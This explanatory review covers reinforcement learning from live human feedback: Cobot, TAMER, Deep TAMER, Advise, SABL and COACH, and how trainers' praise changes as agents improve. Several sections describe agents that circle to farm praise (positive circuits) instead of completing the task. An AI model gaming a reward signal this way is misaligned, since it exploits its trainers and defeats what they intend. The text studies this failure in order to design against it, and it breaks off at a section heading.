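# Learning online from live human feedback: stability, feedback loops and people who adapt to the agent

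## What is learning from a person's live reactions, and how does the person change?

Learning from live human feedback is a kind of machine learning in which a program changes its behaviour while a person watches and reacts to it. Researchers call the program the agent and its rule for choosing an action in each situation its policy. The trainer is the person whose reactions update the agent, whether or not they mean to teach it. Live feedback is any reaction that updates the agent during or soon after the interaction, such as praise, a correction, an accepted suggestion or a frown. Most of the research belongs to reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent tries actions and receives numerical rewards. A programmer usually writes the rule that assigns these rewards, but here they come from a person, who may score the same act differently on the hundredth day than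 on the first.

The results of an early case, Cobot, look odd until one takes this into account. Cobot was a software character in LambdaMOO, a text-only online world whose users chatted and typed out gestures in shared rooms. *Cobot*, by Isbell, Shelton and colleagues, describes an experiment that ran there from 10 May to 10 October 2000. Every few minutes Cobot picked one of nine actions, which included staying silent, bringing up sport or politics, introducing two users to each other, and starting a "roll call", a local word game in which people chime in if they agree with a phrase. Any user could type a command to reward or punish it. A typed hug or spanking also counted, but with less weight. The program credited any feedback that arrived before its next action to the action it had just taken. It kept a separate policy for each user and blended the policies of whoever was in the room.

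Over the five months Cobot took 63,123 of these actions and collected 3,171 rewards and punishments from 254 users, roughly one for every twenty actions. Of those users, 218 gave feedback 20 times or fewer, while one, known as User M, gave it 594 times. User M liked roll calls, and the policy Cobot learned for M chose them 99% of the time. By the usual measure, though, the experiment failed, because average reward should rise as an agent learns and Cobot's fell. Even M gave feedback less often over time, although Cobot had learned what M liked.

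Isbell and colleagues offer two explanations for the falling score. One is that some users got bored, since novelty counted for a lot in LambdaMOO and a popular feature could become an irritant. The other is that some users were satisfied and stopped bothering to reply. The second explanation has better evidence, though it comes from only M and one other dedicated user. The first rests mostly on the researchers' own experience of LambdaMOO, and they admit that it is hard to quantify. If both are right, the score fell both when users wanted the agent to do something else and when they were happy for it to carry on.

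### One turn of the loop

The owner of a robot vacuum cleaner can tap thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a phone to rate what it does. It is 8 p.m., dinner is over, the kitchen floor is dirty and the battery is half full. These facts are the state, the information on which the agent's choice depends. The available actions are to clean the kitchen, clean the hall, return to the charging dock or wait. The policy gives each action a probability in each state, and tonight the robot cleans the kitchen. The owner sees this and taps thumbs-up.

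The software now has to turn the tap into a number, say +1, and work out which action prompted it. People react late, so the tap may be a response to something the vacuum did a few seconds ago. In one remedy, described by Knox and Stone (2014) in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, the agent spreads each reward over several recent actions, weighting each by how likely a person is to take that long to react. The reward then changes the policy, so the vacuum is a little more likely to head for the kitchen the next evening. The owner sees the new behaviour and reacts to it. There is no written formula for the reward, and Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues (2020), in *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward function as being in the teacher's mind.

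How far one tap moves the vacuum depends on the learning rate. Suppose the agent keeps a running estimate of the reward for cleaning the kitchen at eight, and that it stands at 0.2. A common update is

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (reward − old estimate).

With a learning rate of 0.1, a thumbs-up raises the estimate from 0.2 to 0.28. With a rate of 0.5, it raises the estimate to 0.6, so one careless tap can undo much of what earlier feedback taught.

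A reward applies to one moment, while value is the total reward an agent can expect from a state onward if it keeps to a given policy. An action that earns no reward itself can therefore be worth taking. People don't give a robot vacuum a thumbs-up for going to its dock, but it has to charge to be able to clean after dinner. The discount factor, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. At 0.9, a reward three steps away counts for about 0.73 of an immediate one. At 0, later rewards count for nothing, so the vacuum has no reason to charge. The effect of discounting over time also depends on the length of a step. Knox and Stone point to a system with a high discount factor, 0.99, but steps of only 5 milliseconds, so a reward one second ahead counted for about 0.13 of an immediate one.

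The advantage of an action is how much better it is than what the current policy would obtain on average in the same situation. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2021), in *Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, write it as A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where Q is the value of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and V is the value of following the policy from s onward. If docking leads to a total of 3.0 and the current policy averages 2.4, docking has an advantage of 0.6. Once the vacuum always docks in that state, the average rises to 3.0 and the advantage falls to zero, even though docking still leads to the same total.

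In much machine learning from human judgement, developers collect a large set of ratings and then train on it for as long as they like, and nothing the agent learns changes those ratings. Online learning means updating the policy during use, so each update changes what the person sees next. The trainer then judges on-policy data, which is behaviour from the same version of the policy that the software is updating, and can object to a mistake the agent began making yesterday. However, nobody can repeat the experiment with the same people in the same frame of mind, which Isbell and colleagues list among their difficulties.

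A system can appear to learn from live feedback when it is using recordings. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, trained a simulated robot arm to move a can past obstacles, using brain signals as part of its reward. The signals were recordings of 12 people from an existing dataset. By the last third of training, the arm succeeded in 39% of attempts, compared with none for an arm that received only sparse rewards for success and penalties for collisions, and 54% for one with a detailed hand-written reward. This is decent evidence that noisy brain signals carry enough information to learn from, but not evidence about how people adapt, because the people recorded could not adjust to the robot as it learned.

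### What counts as a reaction

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down are deliberate and take little effort, but they convey little information. A correction conveys more, since an owner who carries the vacuum from the kitchen to the hall both rejects the kitchen and shows where it should go instead. People also correct agents by blocking them, and Zhang and colleagues describe work that treats a human's veto of a catastrophic action as a rating of that action.

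Other signals come from people's ordinary use of a system. A programmer keeps or deletes a line that a coding assistant proposed. A person chatting with a language model complains about an answer, and developers can train the model on the complaint. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) gives the example of a user who writes "I said YES or NO only". The method has the model score its earlier answer twice, once with the complaint included and once without. The training signal is the difference between the two scores, which shows which words the complaint made less likely.

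A trainer's silence is hard to interpret, and some systems count it as a reward of zero. In experiments that Zhang and colleagues review, researchers told some trainers that their silence meant approval and others that it meant disapproval. The trainers changed what they meant by silence, and the agents did well only if they interpreted it as the trainers meant it.

People send signals through their faces and brain activity without meaning to. Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, filmed 17 people watching a simulated taxi that earned 6 points for a passenger, lost 1 for hitting a roadblock and lost 5 for hitting a parked car. The viewers were not asked to teach the taxi, but their pay depended on its earnings, which gave them a reason to care. The researchers trained a neural network to guess the points from the viewers'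 faces, then let a taxi learn live from ten new viewers, for one episode each. In nine of the ten sessions, the taxi earned more than one that drove at random.

That is a low bar, and faces are hard to read. Only one of the six researchers did significantly better than chance when ranking the three events from the videos. A smile can mean satisfaction or frustration. Cui and colleagues also note that their model leaves out changes in what viewers expect of the agent, and that people who know the system reads faces may fake their expressions.

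Brain responses are harder to fake. When people notice an error, electrodes on the scalp pick up a wave called an error-related potential. *Intrinsic interactive reinforcement learning* (Kim, Kirchner and colleagues, 2017) used this wave as the only live reward for a robot arm that had to learn which hand gesture meant left, right or forward. Seven people worked with a simulated arm and seven with a real one. The detector's balanced accuracy, which averages its hit rates on errors and on correct moves, was 91% with the simulated arm and 90% with the real one. The simulated arm made an average of about ten wrong moves in 90, with significantly fewer in the second half. The researchers had first trained it on another person's gestures with perfect artificial feedback, which gave it a head start. With the real arm, accuracy was only 73% for two of the seven people.

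An involuntary signal can still change. Liu, Iwane and colleagues (2026), in *Brain-Computer Interface Training Fosters Perceptual Skills to Detect Errors*, had 32 people steer a cursor for five days while the computer bent its path by a few degrees on half of the trials. Two groups received different kinds of feedback, and in both, a late component of the brain's response to the same 6-degree error grew from about 0.9 to 1.5 microvolts. The cursor did not adapt over those days. A detector tuned on the first day would therefore have received a different signal on the fifth. These people were practising error detection on purpose, so someone idly watching a robot may change less.

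### Four reasons for less praise

Engineers call this kind of drift nonstationarity, meaning that the relation between what the agent does and the feedback it receives changes over time. Reinforcement learning has other sources of nonstationarity too. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) reviews methods whose rewards change during training and identifies live human guidance as the family in which the change comes from an outside trainer. When the agent also changes in response to the trainer, the process is called co-adaptation.

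Suppose the vacuum now cleans the kitchen every evening at eight. In the first ten evenings, the owner taps thumbs-up nine times. A month later, the owner taps it only three evenings in ten and never taps thumbs-down. If the software scores silence as zero, the average reward has dropped from 0.9 to 0.3. With a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate for cleaning at eight starts at 0.9 and falls below 0.5 after about eleven evenings. If the estimate for cleaning at dawn is 0.5, the vacuum then switches to dawn. Whether the switch is sensible depends on why the owner taps less often.

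Perhaps the owner's standard of comparison has changed, so that a clean kitchen, a pleasant surprise in the first week, is normal by the fifth. Bahrpeyma reports that trainers tend to reward improvement over the learner's current competence, which makes their feedback policy-dependent, meaning that it depends on the agent's current behavior as well as on the action. If so, the vacuum should keep its schedule and treat the missing praise as "no better than usual". A new burst of taps would indicate a further improvement, such as cleaning the corners.

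The owner may also be tapping less because they have learned that the vacuum comes at eight with or without a tap, and so save their taps for telling it something new. People also use different teaching strategies. Some reward good actions and ignore bad ones, while others mainly punish, and, according to Zhang and colleagues, experience of training pets can affect which strategy a person adopts. Trainers also shape their signals to suit what they believe the machine can detect. Li and colleagues had 561 visitors to a science museum in Amsterdam train a game-playing agent with keypresses, and told some of them that the agent would also learn from their faces. Those visitors tended to exaggerate their expressions, although only the keypresses had any effect. If the vacuum's owner now taps only when they have something new to tell it, silence means approval, and the agent should learn more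 from each rare tap than it did in the first week.

Tiredness would produce the same log. Li and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which trainers gave copious feedback at the start and very little later, and they suggest that people get tired of pressing buttons. Unlike the silence of a teacher who deliberately gives little feedback, a tired owner's silence is not a judgment of the agent's behavior. The agent should treat evenings when the owner is too tired to respond as missing data and leave its estimate unchanged. It should also ask for less feedback, perhaps one question a week, or rely on something the owner already does.

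The last possibility is that the owner wants something else. Perhaps a baby is now asleep at eight, or the owner has come to believe that the noise bothers the neighbours. This is the only case in which switching to dawn is reasonable, and the sooner the vacuum does it the better. Knox and Stone recommend that agents give recent feedback more weight than old feedback, because the trainer's inner reward function probably changes as a session goes on. That is good advice when the owner has a baby, but it makes matters worse when the owner is tired and the system scores silence as zero, because the agent then discards a month of sincere praise in favour of two weeks of silence. The vacuum could ask whether eight is still a good time. A "no" would settle the matter quickly, but each question also uses up some of a tired owner's limited patience.

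## Why is a person's praise or blame not an ordinary reward?

A programmer's reward usually scores a single moment, and the learning algorithm has to work out what that moment leads to. A chess program that earns a point only for checkmate must learn which early moves help. When the owner of the robot vacuum taps thumbs-up as it turns towards its dock, nothing useful has happened yet, but the owner approves because they expect the turn to lead there. The tap already reflects this prediction, which a reinforcement learning algorithm would otherwise have to compute, so an algorithm that also adds up all the taps it expects later counts the future twice.

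In *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, Knox and Stone (2009) built the TAMER (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) algorithm on this idea. TAMER treats feedback as a label on what the agent has just done.

### How TAMER works

TAMER keeps a model that predicts how much feedback the trainer would give for each action in each state. At every step the program checks whether the trainer has pressed a key since the last one. If so, it corrects the model by a fraction of the difference between the feedback it received and the feedback it predicted. It then takes the action with the highest predicted feedback in the new state. It does not account for feedback that might come later, which amounts to a discount factor of 0.

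When the trainer gives no feedback, TAMER skips the update, because the trainer may be satisfied or may have stopped paying attention. A vacuum running TAMER would therefore have kept its estimate of 0.9 for cleaning at eight, however many evenings passed without feedback. The agent also doesn't experiment deliberately. It switches actions when punishment lowers its prediction for a bad action below its prediction for another. This works as long as the trainer knows which actions are good, but the agent has no way to find a good action that the trainer has never thought of.

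TAMER spreads the credit from each keypress over recent actions to allow for slow reactions. Knox and Stone assume that nobody can respond in under 0.2 seconds. In their faster task, where the agent acted every 0.15 seconds, they treated all delays between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds as equally likely. If the trainer presses a key just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The 0.2 and 0.6 second limits are a designer's estimates, and later versions of TAMER have used quite different ones.

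The first experiments used two simulated tasks. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, with two practice runs before a third that counted. By the third game of that run, their agents cleared an average of 65.89 lines. The best comparable program that learned step by step needed 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched directly over whole policies eventually did far better. One reached 586,103 lines, but only after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, a car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it has the speed to climb out. Nineteen people trained agents for three runs of 20 attempts, the first for practice. Their agents did better over the first five attempts than a standard reinforcement learning program tuned for that length of run, and about as well afterwards. Agents with the worst trainers did somewhat worse than the program.

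The evidence for fast early learning is good, particularly in Tetris, although the trainers had practised and knew the goal from the start. The experiments provide little evidence about what happens later. Most of the Tetris trainers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they thought the agent would not get any better, so the later games did not test how the agent and trainer would affect each other.

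In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) extended the method to an agent that receives only the pixels of the Atari game Bowling. A neural network with that much input normally needs far more examples than one person can supply. They first trained part of the network to compress images from random play, which needed no human feedback, and left only the remaining layers for the trainer to teach. The program also stored each piece of feedback with the actions from 0.2 to 4 seconds earlier that it might refer to, and kept learning from this store between keypresses. Fifteen minutes of feedback produced an agent that played better than people, and often better than its own trainer, so a person can evidently judge the game better than they can play it. Reinforcement learning programs of the time scored between 35 and 70 out of 270 after days of training.

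### When praise adds up

TAMER does not plan ahead, so a person has to tell a robot vacuum trained with it about every turn. Raising the discount factor would let the agent plan, but it also causes a problem that appears in a very small example.

Suppose the owner is teaching the vacuum to return to its dock. Each step towards the dock earns +1, each step away earns −0.5, and reaching the dock ends the session. The vacuum is one step away. If it docks, it collects 1 and nothing more. If it backs off, it loses 0.5, but it then earns 1 for coming forward again, and it can repeat this for ever. With discount factor γ, the total value of going back and forth is

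−0.5 + γ − 0.5γ² + γ³ − … = (γ − 0.5)/(1 − γ²).

The value of going back and forth exceeds 1 once γ passes about 0.82. At γ = 0.8 it is 0.83, so the vacuum docks. At 0.9 it is 2.1 and at 0.99 about 24.6, so the vacuum never docks. An agent that looks only one step ahead compares +1 with −0.5 and docks. The owner's feedback was right at every step, yet an agent that is better at maximizing it behaves worse.

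One known kind of added reward can't cause this. The designer assigns every state a fixed number, its potential, and the agent's added reward for each move is the discounted potential of the state it enters minus the potential of the state it leaves. The agent then gains nothing by going in a circle, and, as Bahrpeyma explains, the best policy is the same as it was without the added reward. The owner's taps don't fit this rule, because every round trip gives the agent a net reward of 0.5.

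The example depends on the owner praising more than they punish, as people do. In later work on discounting, Knox and Stone looked at 46 people who had trained agents in Tetris or Mountain Car. Forty-five gave more positive than negative reward in total, and the other gave equal amounts. Even the eight Tetris trainers whose agents could not clear ten lines a game gave more praise than blame.

A reinforcement learning program then maximized each of the feedback models from the 19 Mountain Car trainers over 4,000 attempts, at a range of discount factors. At a factor of 1, all 19 models produced the worst possible performance, and at 0.99, 18 of them did. The failing agents collected more predicted praise than the successful ones. However, the trainers had given their feedback to a short-sighted agent and might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

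Knox and Stone addressed that objection with a live experiment. People recruited online taught a simulated robot to find water in a grid of 30 squares, where the shortest route took 19 moves. Each person was randomly assigned an agent with a discount factor of 0, 0.7, 0.9, 0.99 or 1. Success fell as the discount factor rose. The feedback of 35 of the 42 trainers contained at least one loop with a positive total, which Knox and Stone call a positive circuit. These loops arose even though the praise and blame keys were equal in size, at +1 and −1, because people pressed the praise key more often in the wrong places.

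The trainers also taught differently depending on the agent's discount factor. Every trainer gave more praise than punishment when it was 0, while most gave more punishment than praise when it was 0.99 or above. One trainer in the 0.9 group reported that the robot hardly responded to the reward key and that only punishment worked. Because trainers were randomly assigned to agents, this is good evidence that the algorithm altered the feedback, though each group had only seven to ten people. The extra punishment did not fix the far-sighted agents' poor performance, perhaps because preventing every loop of actions that earns more praise than punishment requires being much harsher than most people find natural.

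### Letting the task continue

In the vacuum example, docking is unattractive because it ends the praise. If the vacuum instead returned to its starting point after docking, the direct route would earn +1 at every step. At a discount factor of 0.9, that is worth 10 in total, against 2.1 for going back and forth. A continuing task like this also cancels the effect of a trainer's general cheerfulness, because adding the same amount to every reward raises the value of every policy equally. In a task that ends, the added reward favours whichever policy lasts longest.

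Knox and Stone repeated the grid experiment in this form with 107 usable trainers. The discount factor now made little difference to success as long as it was below 1, so looking further ahead no longer hurt performance. Of the 19 agents that people had successfully trained at 0.99, 18 could find the water from every one of ten squares off the usual route. With that route blocked, 9 of the 19 found another way, compared with 1 of 14 at 0.9 and none at lower factors. The agents trained at 0.99 had learned something about where the goal was, while the others had mostly learned a list of moves.

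The remedy relied on the grid being tiny. The program could recalculate the value of all 30 squares about 40 times per move, which is impossible in a realistic task, where agents mostly update the states near their current one. When Knox and Stone limited the planning in this way, the median agent needed 250 moves to reach the water for the first time, instead of 70. They again attribute this to the positivity of human reward. The program starts by valuing every square at zero, and praise raises the value of the squares around the agent. Squares it has never seen stay at zero and look worse, so it stays near the squares where it has been praised. It then never gets near the goal, so the trainer cannot praise it there.

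Making all feedback negative gives the agent a reason to finish quickly, but the designer must know in advance that every possible ending is good. Knox and Stone added a pit to the grid, closer to the start than the water, and with purely negative reward the best plan is to jump into the pit. They advised keeping agents in practical systems short-sighted for the time being. This seems reasonable if the trainer is willing to comment on every turn, but it leaves the trainer to do all the planning.

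### Feedback as evidence

The cycles arise because the agent treats each tap as something worth having. A tap can instead be evidence about which action is right, and evidence doesn't become more valuable when the agent goes round and collects it again. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping*, take this approach with an algorithm called Advise. It counts how often the trainer has called an action right in a given state, subtracts the number of times they called it wrong, and calls the difference Δ. If each label is correct with probability C, the probability that the action is right is

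C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

If a trainer is correct 80% of the time, one "right" gives a probability of 0.8 that the action is right, a second raises it to 0.94 and a third to 0.98. More praise can never raise it above 1. In the docking example, every trip back and forth would add another "wrong" for backing away, so the evidence against the loop would keep growing.

The agent usually also receives a reward from its environment, such as a game score. Advise gives each action one probability based on the feedback and another based on the agent's own experience, multiplies the two, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If cleaning has a probability of 0.4 based on experience and 0.8 based on feedback, and waiting is the only other action, the combined policy cleans with a probability of about 0.73.

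A reviewer of the paper for the NeurIPS conference objected that counting labels turns them into values after all. This is true arithmetically, but the algorithm never adds the count to future counts or seeks out states where the count will rise. Such addition caused the trouble in the grid.

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger with a simulated teacher. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise clearly beat three methods that converted feedback into numerical rewards. When the teacher labelled half of the actions and was right 80% of the time, Advise was still ahead in Frogger, but one of the other methods did better in Pac-Man. The simulated teacher made errors at a fixed rate, as the formula assumes, so these tests show how well Advise works when its assumptions hold, but not how well those assumptions describe people.

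The Advise algorithm learns nothing from silence. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015) argue in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* that this discards information. If a dog trainer gives treats for good behaviour and never punishes, withholding a treat suggests to the dog that it did something wrong. Their algorithm, SABL (strategy-aware Bayesian learning), models a trainer with three probabilities: that they misjudge an action, that they stay silent after an action they consider correct, and that they stay silent after one they consider wrong.

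Suppose a robot vacuum can clean now or wait, and its owner misjudges 5% of its actions. The owner stays silent after 10% of the actions they like and 90% of those they dislike. If cleaning is right, the probability of silence after it is 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. If cleaning is wrong, the probability is 0.86. A vacuum that starts out 50% sure that cleaning is right, cleans and gets no response should therefore lower that probability to 14%. If the owner had the opposite habits and spoke up mostly to complain, the same silence should raise it to 86%. If the owner were equally likely to stay silent after actions they like and actions they dislike, silence should not change it.

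The designer seldom knows these rates beforehand, so a second version, I-SABL, estimates them during training. Once explicit feedback has established the right action in some situations, the program can estimate whether this trainer tends to stay silent after right actions or wrong ones, and use that to interpret silence in other situations.

Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a cartoon dog to chase off rats that approached from 12 points around the screen. In 125 of 227 sessions, people mostly rewarded correct actions and stayed silent after mistakes. They gave feedback on both in 93 sessions and mainly punished mistakes in only 6. The researchers had recruited these volunteers partly from among dog trainers. Among paid online workers, giving feedback on both was by far the most common strategy, so an agent can't safely assume that silence means the same thing from everyone.

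In the first study, SABL learned the complete task in 53% of sessions, against 17% and 19% for two programs that averaged feedback as numbers. SABL was set to assume equal silence rates there, so it ignored silence, and the gain must have come from treating feedback as evidence or from details such as counting only the last keypress after each action. The second study did test whether learning from silence helps. I-SABL reached a fully correct policy in significantly fewer steps than SABL, with 26 people who completed at least one session, most of whom tended to reward and not punish. The dog's actions did not affect where the next rat appeared, so neither study shows how these methods perform on tasks where an action affects what happens next.

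### A trainer who does not change

All of these methods assume that the way a trainer gives feedback stays fixed. In Deep TAMER, a hidden function assigns feedback to each state and action. Zhang and colleagues point out that TAMER's feedback model leaves out the agent's current policy, so an action should earn the same praise whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. They contrast it with COACH, which interprets feedback as an advantage. Advise assumes a fixed rate of correct labels, and SABL assumes fixed error and silence rates and a single target policy.

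The researchers knew that people might not give feedback the way their methods assumed. In 2009 Knox and Stone called human feedback a moving target and suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves. They kept updating the model so that it could follow a trainer who changes slowly, but this doesn't reveal why the feedback changed. On a robot, TAMER later unlearned behaviour that its trainer had taught it. Deep TAMER stores old feedback and keeps learning from it, which could make matters worse when a trainer has changed their mind. Griffith and colleagues concede that a fixed rate of correct labels may not be enough to describe real people. In the first study by Loftin and colleagues, trainers used the same strategy in both halves of about 85% of sessions. That is reassuring, but these were single short sessions, so they don't show whether people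 stay consistent over months of living with a machine.

Over months, a wrong assumption about how often a person gives feedback can cause serious errors. In the first ten evenings the vacuum's owner tapped thumbs-up nine times, which fits the owner in the SABL example, who stays silent after only 10% of the actions they like. Suppose the designer fixes the rates at that point, and the owner then settles into tapping on three evenings in ten while still liking the cleaning. Each tap multiplies the odds that cleaning is right by 19, and each silent evening divides them by about 6. Seven silences outweigh three taps, so after about 64 such evenings the vacuum's estimate would be that cleaning at eight was probably a mistake, even though it had never received a thumbs-down. I-SABL could revise the rates, but it fits one set of habits to the whole history, so it would average the owner's frequent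 early taps with the less frequent later ones.

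## Do people judge an action by how well the agent already behaves?

TAMER, Advise and SABL are all built on the assumption that people react to an action the same way whether the agent is a beginner or an expert. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* by having people grade the same step taken by virtual dogs with different histories.

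Online workers were asked to teach a dog to cross a small grid to a yellow square as fast as possible without stepping on green squares. The researchers told each worker that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them how such a dog behaved. A bad dog cut straight across the green, an alright dog avoided the green but took a detour, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. The workers graded every step on a slider from −50 to 50, where zero meant doing nothing and other points stood for praise, treats, a scolding or a mild electric shock.

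The dog actually followed a script. It made the trip three times and behaved as the trainer expected on the first two. On the third trip, every dog behaved like an alright one, whatever feedback it had received. The researchers compared the grades that the three groups gave the first step of that third trip. If people judge a step only by the step itself, those grades should have been about the same.

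| Dog's behaviour on the first two trips | Mean grade | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

The groups differed overall (Kruskal–Wallis test, p < 0.01). People who had watched a bad dog gave higher grades than either of the other groups (p < 0.01 for both, after correction for multiple comparisons), which did not differ significantly from each other. The researchers also used Wilcoxon signed-rank tests to compare each group's grades with zero. The results were Z = 1.71 after a bad dog (p < 0.05, one-sided), −3.15 after an alright dog (p < 0.01, two-sided) and −2.33 after a good dog (p < 0.05, one-sided). The evidence that the groups differed is therefore stronger than the evidence that people graded the improving dog above zero, which would not have reached p < 0.05 in a two-sided test.

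The version published at the International Conference on Machine Learning has the same numbers as MacGlashan and colleagues' preprint, but it renames the groups "improving", "steady" and "degrading". Neither version gives the group sizes, though the means, standard deviations and test results are consistent with very roughly 15 to 20 people in each. The labels may also have contributed to the effect, since someone who hears that a dog is bad may judge it leniently from the start. The result is still good evidence that feedback is policy-dependent, because the step was identical and only the dog's record differed.

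### Is the trainer just tired?

MacGlashan and colleagues accept that praise could taper because people get tired, and not just because their standard rises. Their experiment avoids this problem because everyone had graded two short trips before the step that counted. It does not show how much of the tapering in longer sessions comes from tiredness.

*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) followed praise for longer. In it, 37 people trained a virtual dog over eight simulated days to follow a path around a garden and into a house. This dog also followed a script, in which it moved badly at first, was nearly always right by the fourth day and made no mistakes on the sixth and seventh. On a scale from −1 to 1, praise for correct steps along the path fell by about 0.03 a day and was still about 0.65 on the last day.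 Another 41 people trained a dog that performed perfectly for seven days in a row. Their praise fell by about 0.05 a day and was about 0.43 on the twelfth day.

These trainers had to respond to every step before they could continue, so they could not stop giving feedback. However, the slider started at "doing nothing", and a tired trainer could have left it near there. The results could therefore reflect a rising standard, fatigue or both, but they show that people keep praising behaviour long after the agent has mastered it.

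MacGlashan and colleagues point out that professional animal trainers learn from behaviour analysis, the field that studies such training, to taper rewards for a good action as the animal adopts it. They also learn to give differential feedback, with bigger rewards for bigger improvements and bigger punishments for bigger lapses. Because trainers are taught to reward improvement too, they may praise a mediocre action while it is progress and punish it once the animal can do better. For example, a puppy that sits for one second might get a treat in its first lesson but a "no" in its tenth.

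### Reward as communication

Ho and colleagues also tested whether people mean a treat as an incentive or as a message that the dog has just done the right thing. In one experiment, 39 people graded single steps by 24 different dogs on the garden path. Thirty-six gave feedback that would have let a reward-seeking dog collect reward by going round in circles, much as Knox and Stone's trainers had with their robot. The result hardly changed with how the feedback was labelled. Another 80 people used either physical consequences, such as shocks and biscuits, or only spoken praise and scolding, and 36 of 40 in the first group and 35 of 40 in the second gave feedback that rewarded such loops.

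People might correct this once they saw a dog exploit it, so the researchers had them train dogs that actually learned. Some of the algorithms maximized reward, and others treated feedback as evidence about which actions the teacher considered correct. The experiment had three versions with 180 people each, and in one of them the learner was a virtual four-year-old instead of a dog. People taught every kind of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at teaching the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximizers tended to stay outside the house collecting praise, and people did not respond by praising correct steps less. In two of the versions, they gave some of these learners slightly more praise for correct steps.

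This need not conflict with Knox and Stone's experiment, in which trainers punished more when the agent looked further ahead. Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and punishment, while Ho and colleagues measured praise for particular correct steps. An agent that wanders more gives its trainer more to punish, so the balance can shift even if the trainer grades each step as before.

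People also interpret feedback as a message when they are only observing it. Sarin, Ho and colleagues (2021), in *Punishment is Organized around Principles of Communicative Inference*, found that people expect a harmless punishment that sends a clear message to work as well as a harmful one. Ho and colleagues describe older research in which learners took praise as a bad sign if they believed the teacher already knew their ability. For example, praising a skilled cook for boiling an egg suggests low expectations of the cook. Those learners evidently understood that praise depends on the teacher's opinion of the person receiving it.

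Communication alone does not explain why praise tapers. If a treat only means "correct", it should mean the same on the twelfth day as on the first. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves this out, and suggest adding the teacher's beliefs about what the learner already knows.

### Advantage as a model of praise

MacGlashan and colleagues propose that human feedback resembles the advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the value of an action minus the average value of the actions the current policy would take.

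Suppose cleaning the kitchen is worth 1 to the vacuum's owner and waiting is worth 0. If the vacuum cleans with probability p, the expected value V is p, so cleaning has an advantage of 1 − p and waiting has an advantage of −p. When p is 0.5, an owner who follows this model gives feedback of 0.5 for cleaning and −0.5 for waiting. When p has risen to 0.9, the same owner gives only 0.1 for cleaning and −0.9 for waiting, even though their preferences haven't changed.

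The model also accounts for people rewarding improvement. Suppose the vacuum has a third option, cleaning half the kitchen, which is worth 0.5. If the vacuum nearly always waits, V is close to 0 and cleaning half the kitchen earns feedback of about 0.5. If it nearly always cleans the whole floor, V is close to 1 and the same action earns about −0.5.

The dog experiment matches this pattern only in part. People graded the alright step positively when the dog had been bad and negatively when it had been good, as the model predicts. When the dog had always been alright, the step was no better or worse than usual, so its advantage was zero, but people gave it −18.3. They seem to have compared the dog with the shortest route as well as with its own past. The model also predicts no praise for a dog that always takes the right step, but Ho and colleagues' trainers still gave 0.43. The advantage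 therefore describes how feedback changes better than how positive or negative it is.

### How COACH learns

MacGlashan and colleagues based an algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), on this model. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy, and the critic estimates how much better or worse each action turned out than expected. In COACH, the human trainer replaces the critic.

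The update comes from asking how a small change to the policy would affect its value. Suppose one adjustable number, θ, controls the vacuum's choice between cleaning and waiting. Let π(a) be the probability of action a, and ∇π(a) the rate at which that probability changes as θ increases. The value of the policy is the sum of π(a)Q(a) over the two actions, so its rate of change is

∇V = Σ ∇π(a) Q(a) = Σ π(a) × [∇π(a) / π(a)] × Q(a).

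The last expression is an average over the actions the agent actually takes, which means the program can estimate it from one action at a time. Subtracting V from each Q makes no difference, because the probabilities always add up to 1 and their rates of change therefore add up to 0. That turns Q into the advantage. COACH then replaces the advantage with the trainer's feedback, f:

change in θ = learning rate × f × ∇π(a) / π(a).

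In a task with many steps, Q depends on θ too, because the policy also determines the agent's later actions. Richard Sutton and colleagues proved in 1999 that the formula still holds if each state is weighted by how often the policy reaches it, with later visits discounted.

If the probability of cleaning, p, is a logistic (S-shaped) function of θ, then ∇π(a)/π(a) is 1 − p for cleaning and −p for waiting. At a learning rate of 1, a thumbs-up for cleaning, worth +1, raises p from 0.5 to 0.62, or from 0.9 to 0.91. Silence counts as zero, so it leaves the policy unchanged.

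On a robot, the program also has to work out which actions the feedback refers to. COACH assumes that feedback arrives a fixed number of steps after the action. It also keeps an eligibility trace, a fading record of recent actions. At every step, the program multiplies the trace by a number λ between 0 and 1, then adds ∇π(a)/π(a) for the action taken that many steps earlier. Feedback changes the policy in proportion to the whole trace, so the most recent actions in the trace get the most credit.

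### The robot that unlearned

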